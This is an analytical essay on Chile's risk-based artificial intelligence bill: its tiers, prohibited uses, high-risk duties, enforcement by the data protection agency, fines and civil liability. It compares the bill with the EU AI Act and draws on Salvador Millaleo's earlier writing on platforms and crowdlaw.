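# Salvador Millaleo on Chile's artificial intelligence bill and risk-based regulation

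## Millaleo and the origins of Chile's AI bill

Salvador Millaleo Hernández is a Chilean lawyer and sociologist who teaches at the University of Chile's Faculty of Law. He calls himself a Mapuche lawyer, after Chile's largest Indigenous people, and specialises in Indigenous rights, fundamental rights and the internet. Chile has spent several years trying to write a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress its bill (Boletín, or bill number, 16821-19) on 7 May 2024. The bill's duties increase with the harm an AI system could do, an approach modelled on the European Union's AI Act. The Chamber of Deputies passed a version in October 2025. The bill was still before the Senate in 2026 when the government of Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, moved to replace its text.

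### Millaleo's career and writings

Millaleo completed his law studies at the University of Chile in 1999 and earned a doctorate in sociology at Bielefeld University in Germany in 2009. He does research at his faculty's Human Rights Centre and became an associate professor in March 2025. According to a biography from Digitally Connected, a network concerned with young people and digital media, he has worked as a legislative adviser in Congress and served on the citizens' council that observed Chile's constitutional process under President Michelle Bachelet. He advised the interior minister on Indigenous affairs until 2022 and sat on the council of the National Human Rights Institute for the 2019–2025 term.

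No text or statement by Millaleo on the AI bill, the earlier bills or the national AI policy has been found, though newspaper columns or committee records may contain one. The University of Chile's repository lists one work on AI under his name, *Situación actual y perspectivas de la inteligencia artificial* (2020), a thesis about how lawyers use AI, for instance in predictive analytics, and what skills they will need. The catalogue entry doesn't specify his role, but he most likely supervised the thesis, since it earned its author a first degree in law, which Millaleo had completed two decades before. Others at the university have addressed the bill directly. Muñoz Valdebenito (2024) wrote a thesis on it under a different supervisor, and Danielle Zaror spoke at a July 2026 webinar from which *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado,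 2026) draws lessons about Chile.

Millaleo's writing on technology and law starts with platforms. In *Los intermediarios de Internet como agentes normativos*, an article in the *Revista de Derecho* of Valdivia, Millaleo Hernández (2015) argued that the companies between internet users and content no longer play the neutral role they once did. They regulate through code or design. A filter that blocks an upload, for example, works as a rule that no judge or official has to apply. Governments that had struggled to control the network found that they could do so through these companies. As the companies' power to set rules grew, so did their legal responsibility, including criminal responsibility. Anyone regulating AI will also face the question of who is responsible for rules built into software, but the article's argument does not settle how a legislature should rank AI systems by risk.

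In a more recent article, *Crowdlaw y parlamento digital en procesos de creación de normas*, Soto Barrientos, Fuentes Bravo and Millaleo Hernández (2024) studied "crowdlaw", the practice of opening lawmaking to the public through digital tools. They argue that such participation needs clear rules and a guaranteed effect on the final decision, and test this mainly on Chile. From 2003 to 2020 the Senate ran a website, Senador Virtual, where people could vote and comment on pending bills. Registered users rose from 4,017 in the first year to 135,979 in 2018, but it was never clear what committees did with the comments. Under the Senate's 2020 rules for the site's successor, staff must send the committee a summary of the contributions, but no one is required to reply to the contributors.

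The article draws stronger evidence from Chile's constitutional conventions. More than a million people backed citizens' proposals during the 2021–2022 process, and the assembly included ten of them in its final draft. In 2023, citizens' proposals had no formal effect. The article also warns that consultation can reduce legitimacy, citing Finland, where supporters of a ban on fur farming trusted politics less after their proposal failed. Brazil's internet law is a more successful example and the closest to technology regulation. The justice ministry posted a draft online in 2009 and received more than 800 contributions. Three more rounds of collaborative drafting followed before the bill went to Congress in 2011, and it became law in 2014.

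This article appeared in January 2024, about three months before the AI bill. It does not discuss AI regulation, and it mentions machine learning only as a tool used to group citizens' comments in Taiwan. But Millaleo and his co-authors do ask that any lawmaking process open to the public let contributors trace what became of their contributions. This standard covers only procedure, so a bill could meet it and still regulate AI badly.

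### Risk-based regulation and the European model

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of a technology that could do more harm. The use matters more than the technique, since the same face-matching software can sort holiday photographs or pick suspects out of a crowd. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024), Aisén Etcheverry, Boric's science minister, explained the idea by saying that an algorithm meant to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music.

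Chile's public sector supplies better examples. Etcheverry (2024), in *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a set of slides from the end of May, listed systems that monitor wildlife in protected areas, manage a hospital's waiting lists, and warn of danger to victims of domestic violence. If the wildlife system fails, the animal count will be wrong, but if the domestic-violence system misses a warning, someone may die. A single set of duties would be either pointless for the wildlife system or too weak for the domestic-violence system, which is the main reason to grade duties by risk. Grading is difficult because somebody often has to do it before anyone knows how people will use the system.

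The EU AI Act is the best-known law built this way. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's member states gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, two weeks after Boric's bill reached Congress. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. Chatbots and some other systems are subject to disclosure rules, while most other uses face few or no requirements. The Act can also apply to foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. Campusano Droguett and Giesen Espejo (2024), writing in a Chilean law journal, gave this reach as one reason for Chileans to study the Act. The other was that they expected it to influence other countries' laws, as it already had in Chile.

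### From the national policy to the Senate

Chile began with the National AI Policy, which President Sebastián Piñera's government issued in October 2021. The policy guides ministries but does not bind companies. It has three axes: what it calls enabling factors (skilled people, infrastructure and data); the development and adoption of AI; and ethics, regulation, and AI's social and economic effects. Regulation was therefore on the agenda from the start, but as a matter for further work.

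On 24 April 2023, a year before the Boric government's bill, a group of deputies introduced Boletín 15869-19, a motion (*moción*, a bill proposed by legislators). Its 15 articles would have created a National AI Commission to authorise AI systems and keep a register of them. The motion also classified systems by risk and set requirements for transparency, safety and accountability, according to the OECD's entry on it, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026). The deputies stated that they based the motion on the European regulation. They wrote that the EU had adopted the regulation in 2021, but the European Commission had only proposed it that year, and it was still a draft when they introduced their motion.

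In October 2023 Acuña (2023), of the University of Santiago, gave the Chamber's science committee his comments on the motion. He counted its aim of preventing and punishing harm among its merits, but objected to Article 2, which tried to cover present and future AI with a fixed definition based on a list of techniques then in use, although the field changes very fast. The deputies probably followed the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which also relied on a list of techniques that the EU's negotiators later dropped. A system built with an unlisted technique would have escaped the Chilean law however much harm it could do, which defeats the purpose of rules meant to be based on harm.

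Boric's government avoided it too. The President's message, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), describes AI by what it does, as machine-based systems that infer from their input an output, such as a prediction, recommendation or decision, that can influence physical or virtual spaces. This description addresses Acuña's point, whether or not his presentation contributed to the change.

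There were other AI proposals besides the 2023 motion. *Regulación de IA en Chile* (2024), a report from the Catholic University's Centro de Innovación UC, has a section on the AI working groups and bills then before Congress, and the law firm Morrison Foerster lists other pending AI legislation alongside the government's bill. The motion matters more because its text later became part of the general law.

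UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, became involved through Chile's AI policy. While the government was revising the 2021 policy, Chile went through UNESCO's assessment of how ready a country is to apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The decree updating the policy dates from April 2024 but was not published until January 2025. On 2 May 2024 Etcheverry presented the update and the new bill together at La Moneda, the presidential palace, and UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, attended. UNESCO described the bill as combining self-regulation with risk-based rules, and Digital Watch's *Chile introduces updated national AI policy and new AI legislation* noted its similarity to the EU's Act. Azoulay's presence is good evidence of UNESCO's support, but weaker evidence that UNESCO shaped the articles of the bill.

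Five days later the bill went to the Chamber as a message (*mensaje*), the form that a President's bill takes. According to the law firm Carey, the new bill drew on the work already done on the deputies' motion, as well as the national policy, foreign experience and international recommendations on AI ethics. The government also wanted a different balance from the motion's. Radio Nuevo Mundo reported that the ministry meant to weigh protection against innovation, with controlled spaces for testing AI systems and measures for smaller companies. A national commission issuing authorisations fits poorly with that aim, which helps explain why the government did not simply amend the motion.

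There was probably also a constitutional reason. In Chile, only the President may introduce a bill that creates a public service or gives one new powers. The deputies' Commission was hard to reconcile with this rule. The government's bill needed the President's signature in any case, because it assigns enforcement to a data protection agency that did not yet exist in May 2024.

The government's bill was about twice as long as the parliamentary motion, with 31 permanent and 4 transitional articles according to Chile's judiciary, the Poder Judicial de Chile. The Supreme Court reviewed the bill because two of the articles affected the powers of the civil courts. The Chamber then merged the two bills, so the text now carries both numbers. CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* presents the merged text as a joint product of government and parliamentary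 initiatives. This describes its origins fairly, but the four risk tiers and the choice of enforcer come from the government's bill.

The Chamber approved the merged bill in October 2025, about seventeen months after the government introduced its own, and sent it to the Senate, where approval was far from assured. In December, Centro de Políticas Públicas UC's *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), another analysis from the Catholic University, called it essential that Chile agree on how to regulate AI and complained of bills that are debated without result.

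## How the bill sorts AI systems by risk

The bill bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on high-risk uses, requires some disclosure for limited-risk ones and leaves the rest almost unregulated. The bill's first text, in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República por el que inicia* (2024), sets out the original scheme.

### Definition and scope

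The bill's definition of AI, in Article 3, follows one that the OECD updated in 2023 and requires that a system "infers" outputs from its input. A program that learns from past cases to predict new ones clearly infers, but a digital form that adds fixed points for each answer probably doesn't, even if officials rely on both in the same way. An organisation could therefore stay outside the law's scope by using a cruder tool.

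The bill applies to providers, who develop a system to market it or put it into service, and to deployers (*implementadores*), who use one for more than private purposes. Both groups include state bodies. Importers, distributors and authorised representatives in Chile must also comply, as must foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in Chile. If a firm in Madrid ranked job applicants for a shop in Santiago, the bill would apply to the firm even if it had no office in Chile. The EU AI Act has a similar reach, but it also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. The Chilean bill defines such representatives but doesn't require anyone to appoint one, so the authorities may have trouble reaching a company with no local presence.

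Article 2 has three exemptions. The first covers national defence systems that the Defence Ministry lists in a confidential resolution. The second covers research and testing before release, but not tests in real conditions. The third covers free and open-source components, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

### The four tiers

Article 5 classifies uses of AI, and later articles attach the consequences.

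| Tier | Test in the Chilean bill | Consequence | Closest part of the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Incompatible with fundamental rights; Article 6 lists seven categories | Ban | List of eight prohibited practices |
| High risk | Significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumer rights | Seven duties, plus monitoring after release | Safety components of certain regulated products, and uses listed in an annex |
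| Limited risk | Non-significant risk of manipulation, deception or error from interacting with people | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI | Disclosure for chatbots, and labels for synthetic content |
| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only | Almost no duties |

The high-risk test is the hardest to apply, partly because the bill has two versions of it. Under Article 5, a system is high-risk if it "can" negatively affect people's health, safety or rights, especially when it fails or someone misuses it. Almost any consumer software could meet that test. Article 7 is narrower because it requires a "significant risk" of harm, but the definition of significant risk lists factors to combine, such as severity, probability and duration, without setting a threshold. The bill also defines risk as harm to people, although Article 7 covers the environment too. A system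 whose errors destroyed a wetland but injured nobody would fit Article 7 and not Article 5.

These problems matter less than they might, because the tests don't determine which systems the duties apply to. Under Article 30, the science ministry does that by issuing a regulation that lists the high-risk and limited-risk systems. The Technical Advisory Council, an expert body, proposes the list and updates it at least every two years. The ministry can therefore respond to new uses without going back to Congress, though Congress would have to approve any new ban. But nobody can tell from the bill alone whether a particular system, such as software that marks university entrance exams, is high-risk.

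The law could also take effect before the ministry issues the regulation. It would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the regulation. If the law were published in December, the bans could apply within weeks, while the high-risk duties might have no listed systems to apply to for most of a year.

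### Prohibited uses

Article 6 prohibits systems that:

- manipulate people through imperceptible techniques and so cause them physical or mental harm;
- exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or poverty, to change their behaviour in harmful ways;
- categorise people from biometric data, using or inferring sensitive information, in a way that leads to detrimental or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment;
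- score people on their social behaviour, socioeconomic level or personal characteristics, with the same result;
- identify people remotely and in real time from video of public places;
- build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infer emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces or schools.

Therapeutic systems are exempt from the bans on imperceptible manipulation and biometric categorisation if the people exposed to them give informed consent and, where necessary, the health authorities approve.

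Some of the wording is much broader than its likely purpose. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also covers systems that are "harmful and/or affect" people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, particularly those of children. The government probably had content such as fake sexual images in mind. But the phrase could literally cover any harmful system, which would leave few systems in the high-risk tier.

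The social scoring ban has a similar problem. A bank that refuses a loan because of an applicant's income classifies that person by socioeconomic level and treats them worse as a result. The heading refers to "generic" social scoring, and a court could use that word to exclude scores made for one specific purpose. The EU's version is safer because the rule itself limits the ban to cases where the bad treatment occurs in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate.

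The Chilean bill and the EU's Act treat facial recognition in nearly opposite ways. The Chilean ban exempts police and prosecutors when they use real-time identification to prevent or investigate crimes, including minor ones, so it mainly restricts shops, stadiums and other private users. The EU's ban is aimed at the police, who may use the technology only for a few purposes and normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. One purpose is finding suspects in serious crimes. Slides on the Act from DCC UChile, the University of Chile's computer science department, give terrorism, human trafficking, murder and kidnapping as examples. Chile's bill has no such list and no authorisation step of its own, but it requires police use to comply with other laws.

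Chile's bill is stricter than the EU Act on emotion recognition. The final Act bans it in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions, while Article 6 of the bill also bans it in criminal justice and at borders. The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 lists the same four settings and defines significant risk in a very similar way. The bill's drafters seem to have worked partly from that text, which the EU changed before adopting the Act. The bill also omits the final Act's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person.

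### Duties on high-risk and limited-risk systems

Article 8 sets seven requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Risk management:** the risks need continuous assessment throughout the system's life, with a plan for failures.
- **Data governance:** if the system learns from data, the handling of that data must suit its purpose, as far as this is technically possible.
- **Technical documentation:** this must be intelligible and demonstrate compliance.
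- **Record-keeping:** the system must be able to log information and security events while it runs.
- **Transparency:** operators and the people who receive the output must be able to reasonably understand how the system works.
- **Human oversight:** people with technical training must be able to supervise it, with the aim of limiting harm from both intended use and foreseeable misuse.
- **Accuracy and security:** the system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its market or field.

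The EU Act has the same seven requirements in the same order, but it defines them in far more detail and specifies who must meet them. Article 8 of the bill mostly refers to "systems" and doesn't divide the duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. The ministry's regulation could fill this gap, since it will set the minimum content of each duty. It may also set different standards for smaller companies.

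If a high-risk system breaks these rules, Article 9 requires its operator to immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. Article 10 requires deployers to monitor the system after its release. In the EU, providers must do this, using data they collect from the organisations that use their product. The Chilean article appears to have replaced "providers" with "deployers", so deployers must set up a system to collect data from deployers. If Congress kept that wording, a small hospital would have to monitor its software even though the maker can compare results across dozens of hospitals.

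Providers and deployers of limited-risk systems need only "seek" to ensure that people are told they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty is weak, but failing to meet it can still bring a fine. Systems that the law authorises for preventing or investigating crime are exempt unless the public uses them to report crimes. The bill sets no specific duties for systems with no evident risk. Their operators must still follow the general principles in Article 4, such as privacy, non-discrimination and human oversight, but the bill sets no fine for breaking them.

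### Who decides the tier

According to its announcement, published by Semanario Local, the government wanted each company to classify its own AI systems against the official list, instead of having them certified or analysed before they entered the market. Silva Ordóñez, in *Bill regulating artificial intelligence introduced to Congress*, likewise advised companies that they would have to assess their systems thoroughly and use only those that meet the rules for their risk tier. Under the 2023 motion, by contrast, a national commission would have authorised AI systems.

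Self-classification is cheap and quick, which matters to small companies that can't wait months for a permit. But companies also save money by choosing a lower tier, and the bill does little to counter this incentive. No article states who must classify a system, and companies don't have to record their reasons or notify anyone. The data protection agency can demand information from any operator, but it first has to know which systems to ask about. How much discretion companies have will therefore depend on how specific the list is. An entry such as "software that ranks job applicants" would be harder to evade than "systems with a significant effect on employment", which companies could interpret in different ways.

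The risk tiers remained in the bill through its first stage in Congress. Cámara de Comercio de Santiago's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a set of slides from June 2025, reports that the Chamber of Deputies' science committee approved the bill that May, and still describes a classification by risk. The slides also tie each operator's duties to its involvement in the system and its control over it, which the 2024 text barely does. In the slides' version, testing spaces, where companies can try out AI under official supervision, need authorisation from bodies with regulatory or supervisory powers, while the original let any administrative body create one. These differences may reflect amendments, but the slides don't list the articles that the committee changed. In December 2025, after the Chamber's vote, Centro de Políticas Públicas UC proposed dropping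 the risk categories altogether.

### What the bill leaves out of the EU Act

The largest omission is conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the rules before selling it. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of the high-risk uses listed in the annex assess their own systems, while outside bodies check some biometric systems and products such as medical devices. Before release, the provider must also sign a declaration of conformity and, for most listed uses, register the system in an EU database. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk despite being on the list must document why. Chile's bill requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, but it does not require a declaration or registration that would give regulators a record of the check.

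The Chilean bill also lacks some of the EU Act's protections for individuals. DCC UChile's slides on the Act mention a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, and assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights, which the EU requires of public bodies and some other deployers. Under the Chilean bill, people who suffer harm could complain to the agency. The bill mentions explanations only in its general principles, under which an operator should tell people "when appropriate" how a system reached its result.

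The bill has no rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which other companies adapt to many uses. Grading by use works well when each system has only one use, which is not true of these models. The EU requires their developers to document them, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, with further duties for the most powerful models. The closest category in Chile's bill is the "technology provider", which includes suppliers of pre-trained models. Under Article 9, such a supplier helps the operator, where appropriate, to withdraw a system that breaks the rules. But a Chilean clinic that built a triage tool on a foreign model would have no right to learn what data the model was trained on, and would still have to meet the data governance duty as far as it could.

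The bill doesn't require labels on deepfakes and other synthetic content. Its limited-risk tier covers people who interact with an AI system, which leaves out someone who only watches a fake video. The government knew labelling was an option, because the President's message describes China's labelling rule in its survey of foreign laws.

### An alert for victims of domestic violence

The domestic-violence alert on Etcheverry's slides is a good test of the bill's risk tiers. She took the example from a 2024 repository of public algorithms compiled by GobLab UAI, a university group, and gave only its name. Suppose it is trained on old police reports, estimates the chance that a woman's partner will attack her again, and flags the most dangerous cases to officials.

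A system that learns in this way meets the definition of AI, although one that added up fixed points from a questionnaire might not. The state body that uses the system is a deployer, and also a provider if it developed it. The alert is probably not a prohibited use, but it comes close to the social scoring ban because it scores people on their behaviour and characteristics, and a woman with a low score may get less protection. The best argument that the ban doesn't apply is that a score for one specific danger isn't "generic", but this depends on how that one word is interpreted.

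The alert should be high-risk, because a missed warning can lead to a death. But the test leaves room for an official to argue that the alert merely adds to an officer's judgement and so rarely causes harm itself. That argument is weak if officers use the scores to decide whom to visit first. Article 5 also refers to "autonomous" systems and safety components of products, and it is unclear whether a tool that only advises an officer is either. "Autonomous" probably means stand-alone here, but the bill doesn't define it.

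The duties depend on the ministry's list. If the list left the alert out, the alert would most likely drop to the bottom tier, since it reads files and doesn't interact with victims. The EU Act's annex names tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, so there would be little doubt about how to classify the system in the EU if the police ran it. Chile's ministry could copy that entry.

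If the alert were on the list, its operator would have to keep measuring both missed warnings and false alarms. Data governance would include checking who is missing from the police reports, because women who seldom go to the police would look safer than they are. The system would need logs of its scores, an explanation that officers could follow, and staff trained to question low scores as well as high ones. Security would matter more than usual because a leak could reveal a victim's address to her attacker.

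If the system missed a warning and the woman died, this would be a "serious incident" under the bill. Anyone could report it to the agency, which would inform the operator. The operator would have to notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident, but would have no duty to report its own failure to the agency.

### Millaleo's earlier work and the tiers

Two ideas from Millaleo's earlier writing are useful for judging the bill's risk tiers, though he is not known to have applied them to the bill.

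In 2015, Millaleo argued that internet companies make rules through code. Similarly, whoever chooses the score that triggers the domestic-violence alert is in effect making a rule about who gets protection. A developer might do this without any official noticing. Article 8 would make the choice visible through documentation and oversight, but only if the alert is on the high-risk list. Companies also classify their own systems, which gives them some say over which duties they have. The parallel with internet platforms is only partial, however, because the ministry writes the list and the agency can overrule a company that misreads it.

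The second is the standard of traceable public contributions from his 2024 article on crowdlaw. The ministry will make the most important decisions about high-risk systems when it writes the list, after Congress has finished. Civil society has two seats on the council that proposes the list, but the bill doesn't provide for public consultation. The ministry could hold one anyway, and would meet the article's standard if it published a reason for each suggested use it left off the list.

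## Enforcement, institutions and fit with Chilean law

Under the 2024 bill, the science ministry writes the detailed rules with advice from the Technical Advisory Council. The Personal Data Protection Agency investigates breaches and imposes fines, and courts hear appeals and compensation claims. Two arguments from Millaleo's earlier writing are relevant to the Council and to civil liability.

### The ministry, the Council and the Agency

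The science minister has considerable control over the Council. The minister or a delegate chairs it, and eight members represent other ministries and state bodies, including the Agency. The minister appoints the other seven for two-year terms: three academics, two representatives of the technology industry and two of civil society. The Council needs nine members present to meet and decides by majority. If the chair counts towards the nine, the chair and the eight state representatives could adopt a proposed list of high-risk systems without any of the seven appointees present. The ministry could also depart from the Council's proposal, and the bill does not require it to explain why.

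The rules on who may serve have the wrong priorities. Article 16 excludes people with serious criminal convictions, officials who lost their posts for misconduct or poor performance, and people dependent on illegal drugs, but it doesn't mention financial interests. An executive whose company sells recruitment software could therefore vote on whether such software is high-risk.

The best defence of industry's place on the Council is that it has only two seats, knows the products and gives advice that the ministry can reject. Even so, publishing the Council's votes and reasons would take little effort and would show whether a company's objection had kept a system off the list. This would extend to the Council the traceability that Millaleo and his co-authors wanted for public contributions.

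In the message that accompanied the bill, the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia gave one reason for choosing the Agency as enforcer, that every AI system runs on data. This argument is weak for systems that use no personal data, such as software that controls a dam's floodgates, because the Agency would need engineers more than privacy lawyers to oversee them. But most of the prohibited uses involve personal data, and choosing the Agency would spare Chile from paying for a second regulator.

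The Agency would still need money and staff. The Sociable reports that Matías Aránguiz, a law professor at the Catholic University, considers Chile's smaller budget and workforce a major obstacle to applying a system like the EU's. The bill does little to address this. It charges the first year's costs to the science ministry's budget, which the Treasury may top up, and doesn't mention the Agency's budget.

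The bill also lacks a rule for dividing work between the Agency and existing regulators. If a bank used AI to score borrowers, both the Agency and the financial regulator would have an interest in the case. Centro de Políticas Públicas UC has proposed regulating AI sector by sector, which could reduce this overlap but might leave gaps in sectors that have no regulator.

### From a complaint to an appeal

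In the earlier example, a firm in Madrid ranks job applicants for a shop in Santiago. Here we assume that recruitment software is on the high-risk list and that the firm trained its system on records of past hires, nearly all of them men. A woman the shop rejected complains to the Agency.

The Agency can demand information from the firm and the shop, and summon their managers and employees. If it opens a case, it appoints an official to run it and sends the firm charges stating the facts and the rules broken. The firm has 15 working days to respond. The Agency may then allow ten days for evidence on disputed facts, and must give reasons for its decision. The whole procedure can last at most six months, which is short for a case about a foreign company's training data.

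The Agency investigates, brings the charges and decides the case, so the courts provide the independent check. A company can challenge the decision as illegal before a court of appeals within 15 days. A complainant can do the same if the Agency's final decision or a halt to the case harms her. The court may suspend a decision that would cause irreparable harm, and may cancel or change the penalty. The losing side then has 10 working days to appeal to the Supreme Court, which decides without a full hearing.

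Congress asked the Supreme Court for its opinion on this appeal procedure. Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (21 June 2024) broadly approves it. The judges supported the 15-day limit and the power to suspend decisions. More generally, they complained that Chile has around 100 procedures for challenging administrative decisions, each with its own rules. They would prefer specialised administrative courts and, until those exist, a single model for all such cases.

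The judges also suggested giving appellants a chance to fix a defective filing and specifying in the bill what kind of appeal reaches the Supreme Court. They preferred to allow only cassation, a narrower review for legal errors. The bill sends each case to the court of appeals where the appellant is domiciled, but the judges would let appellants choose between the place where the authority made the decision and the place where it had its effects.

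The shop could appeal in Santiago, but the firm has no domicile in Chile, so it is unclear which court could hear its appeal. The bill deliberately covers foreign companies, and a company with no clear route of appeal would have a good argument that its fine was unfair. The judges' model would solve this problem, although their opinion doesn't discuss foreign companies.

### Fines

The bill sets fines in UTM (*unidad tributaria mensual*), a unit that rises with inflation. One UTM was worth about 65,400 pesos, or US$70, in May 2024, when the government introduced the bill.

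| Breach in the 2024 bill | Maximum fine | Value in May 2024 | EU AI Act maximum for the closest breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious: putting a prohibited system into service or using it | 20,000 UTM | 1,310 million pesos (US$1.4 million) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Serious: breaking the seven rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 UTM | 650 million pesos (US$700,000) | €15 million or 3% |
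| Minor: failing to disclose a limited-risk system | 5,000 UTM | 330 million pesos (US$350,000) | €15 million or 3% |

In the EU, large companies face the higher of the fixed amount and the share of turnover, and small ones face the lower. The EU's fixed maximum for a prohibited use is about 27 times Chile's. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU maximum would be €700 million, more than 500 times Chile's. Chile's Agency must consider a company's size and annual sales when setting a fine, but can't exceed the cap. Chile's top fine could close a small Chilean software company, while a global one could treat it as a cost of doing business.

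There are larger gaps in the list of breaches than in the amounts of the fines. Article 24 punishes only the three kinds of breach in the table. The bill sets no fine for an operator that refuses to withdraw a faulty high-risk system, fails to monitor it, ignores the Agency's request for information or misses the 72-hour deadline for notifying victims of a serious incident. It bans placing unacceptable systems on the market but penalises only putting them into service and using them, so a company that advertised a prohibited system and had not yet supplied it to anyone might escape punishment.

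The Agency also has no express power to order a system switched off. It could fine the operator again if the breach continued, which would probably stop a small company but not one that earned more from the system than it paid in fines.

A drafting error could delay the penalties. A transitional article postpones certain rules until the government issues the "regulation of Article 25", but Article 25 sets the fines and doesn't provide for a regulation. The drafters probably meant Article 30, which does. Until Congress corrects the number, a company could argue that no one can collect fines because the Article 25 regulation hasn't been issued.

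### Civil liability

A fine would not compensate the rejected applicant, so she would have to seek damages under Article 28, which allows anyone harmed by the use of an AI system to sue the operator. She could also ask the court to stop the harmful conduct, order measures to prevent more harm, and have the judgment published in a newspaper at the defendant's expense. Article 29 provides for these claims to be heard under summary procedure, which is faster.

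The Corte Suprema supported the faster track but found parts of Article 28 odd. The article allows publication only when the judgment expressly orders it, a condition that already applies to anything a court orders. The judges also thought publication and the preventive measures looked like special forms of compensation.

The main difficulty is how Article 28 fits with Chile's Civil Code. Under the Code's general rule, people must pay for harm they cause intentionally or through negligence. Article 28 mentions only harm that results from using an AI system, so a court could read it as imposing liability without fault. The President's message describes claims under Article 28 as based on fault, and a court would probably agree, since Chilean law treats liability without fault as an exception. But Article 21 makes companies in official testing spaces liable for "any" harm to others, without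 mentioning fault. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to each article to state whether liability requires fault.

It is also unclear who should pay. "Operator" includes the provider, deployer, importer, distributor and authorised representative, and Article 28 doesn't divide liability among them. Diez Ringele (2024) raises the question of whom a victim can sue in *Explorando la responsabilidad civil y el riesgo en el proyecto de ley*, a critical analysis of the bill's liability rules. In the recruitment case, the firm trained the system badly and the shop relied on it without checking. The Civil Code makes people who commit a wrong together liable for the whole loss, but the firm and the shop could each argue that their wrongs were separate, or that they committed none.

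The company that supplied an underlying AI model might avoid Article 28, because the bill defines "technology provider" separately and leaves it out of the list of operators. A supplier that also develops AI systems for the market would probably count as an ordinary provider. Millaleo argued in 2015 that internet companies' responsibility grew with their power to set rules. This suggests that a supplier whose model largely determines how applicants rank should bear some of the liability. The strongest objection is that the supplier of a general model can't foresee every use, whereas the firm and the shop chose this one. A fair rule could make the supplier liable for defects it knew about or hid.

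Even if she sued the right defendant, the applicant would struggle to prove her case. The firm holds the logs and training data, and Article 23 protects source code and trade secrets. The bill gives her no special right to see the evidence and doesn't shift the burden of proof. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have helped claimants in both ways, but abandoned it in 2025.

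### Law 21.719 and the Agency's delayed start

Law 21.719, Chile's new data protection law, already gives people the right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, including decisions based on profiles. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the result. The rejected applicant could use these rights even if the ministry left recruitment software off its list. Organisations must also assess the impact of certain high-risk data processing in advance. The rights in Law 21.719 partly make up for the AI bill's lack of an enforceable right to an explanation, but they do not help people harmed by systems that do not process their personal data.

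The Agency would enforce both laws, with the same maximum fines of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 UTM. Under Law 21.719, the data protection law, fines for repeat offenders can triple, and for larger companies that reoffend they can reach 2% or 4% of annual revenue. The AI bill has no such increase. It also lacks a rule for conduct that breaks both laws, such as training a system on inaccurate personal records. A firm accused of this would argue that the Agency can't punish it twice for the same act, and the Agency would have to decide which law to use. The data protection law would often give it more power.

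The greater problem is that the law creating the Agency does not take effect until 1 December 2026. The law firm Alessandri pointed out in 2024 that there would be a two-year delay, and Congress passed the law later that year.

A proposal would postpone the start of Law 21.719 to December 2027 and enlarge the Agency's governing council from three members to five. It is unclear whether Congress approved the postponement before the original date. The case for the proposal is that an Agency that opened without enough staff or guidance would enforce the law badly, and that two more council members could bring technical knowledge. But a larger council means more appointments to agree on.

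A delay would affect the AI bill directly because the bill would take effect whether or not the Agency is ready. If Congress passed the 2024 text and published it during 2026, the bans would take effect in January 2027, possibly eleven months before anyone could enforce them with fines. People could still sue under Article 28, since the ordinary courts already exist. Congress could avoid the gap by tying the AI law's penalties to the Agency's opening, or by naming a temporary enforcer. The Kast government's substitute amendment could change the plan for supervision.

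### The constitutional protection of brain activity

In 2021 Chile amended Article 19 of its Constitution through Law 21.383. As Pino Pino explains in *Neuroderechos y dogmática constitucional*, the reform requires scientific and technological development to serve people, and requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The AI bill's first article uses similar language about serving human beings, but no article of the bill mentions brain activity.

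Suppose a mining company gives its truck drivers headsets that detect tiredness from brain signals. The bill bans systems that infer emotions at work, but tiredness is not usually considered an emotion, and the EU AI Act's introductory text expressly distinguishes fatigue from emotion. The headset would more likely be high-risk, because the test for that tier includes harm to constitutional rights, though this again depends on the ministry's list. A specific entry for systems that process brain data would be a simple way to connect the AI law to the Constitution.

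Some Chilean scholars doubt that the amendment added anything to existing law. In *La trivialidad de los neuroderechos*, Zúñiga Fajuri, Villavicencio Miranda and colleagues argue that privacy and freedom of thought already protect people from mind-reading technology, just as a new way of killing doesn't require a new right to life. They also criticise the amendment and a related bill for not saying who must obey the rules, who enforces them and what the penalties are. They prefer technical guidelines and supervised testing, which Congress can adjust more easily as the technology changes.

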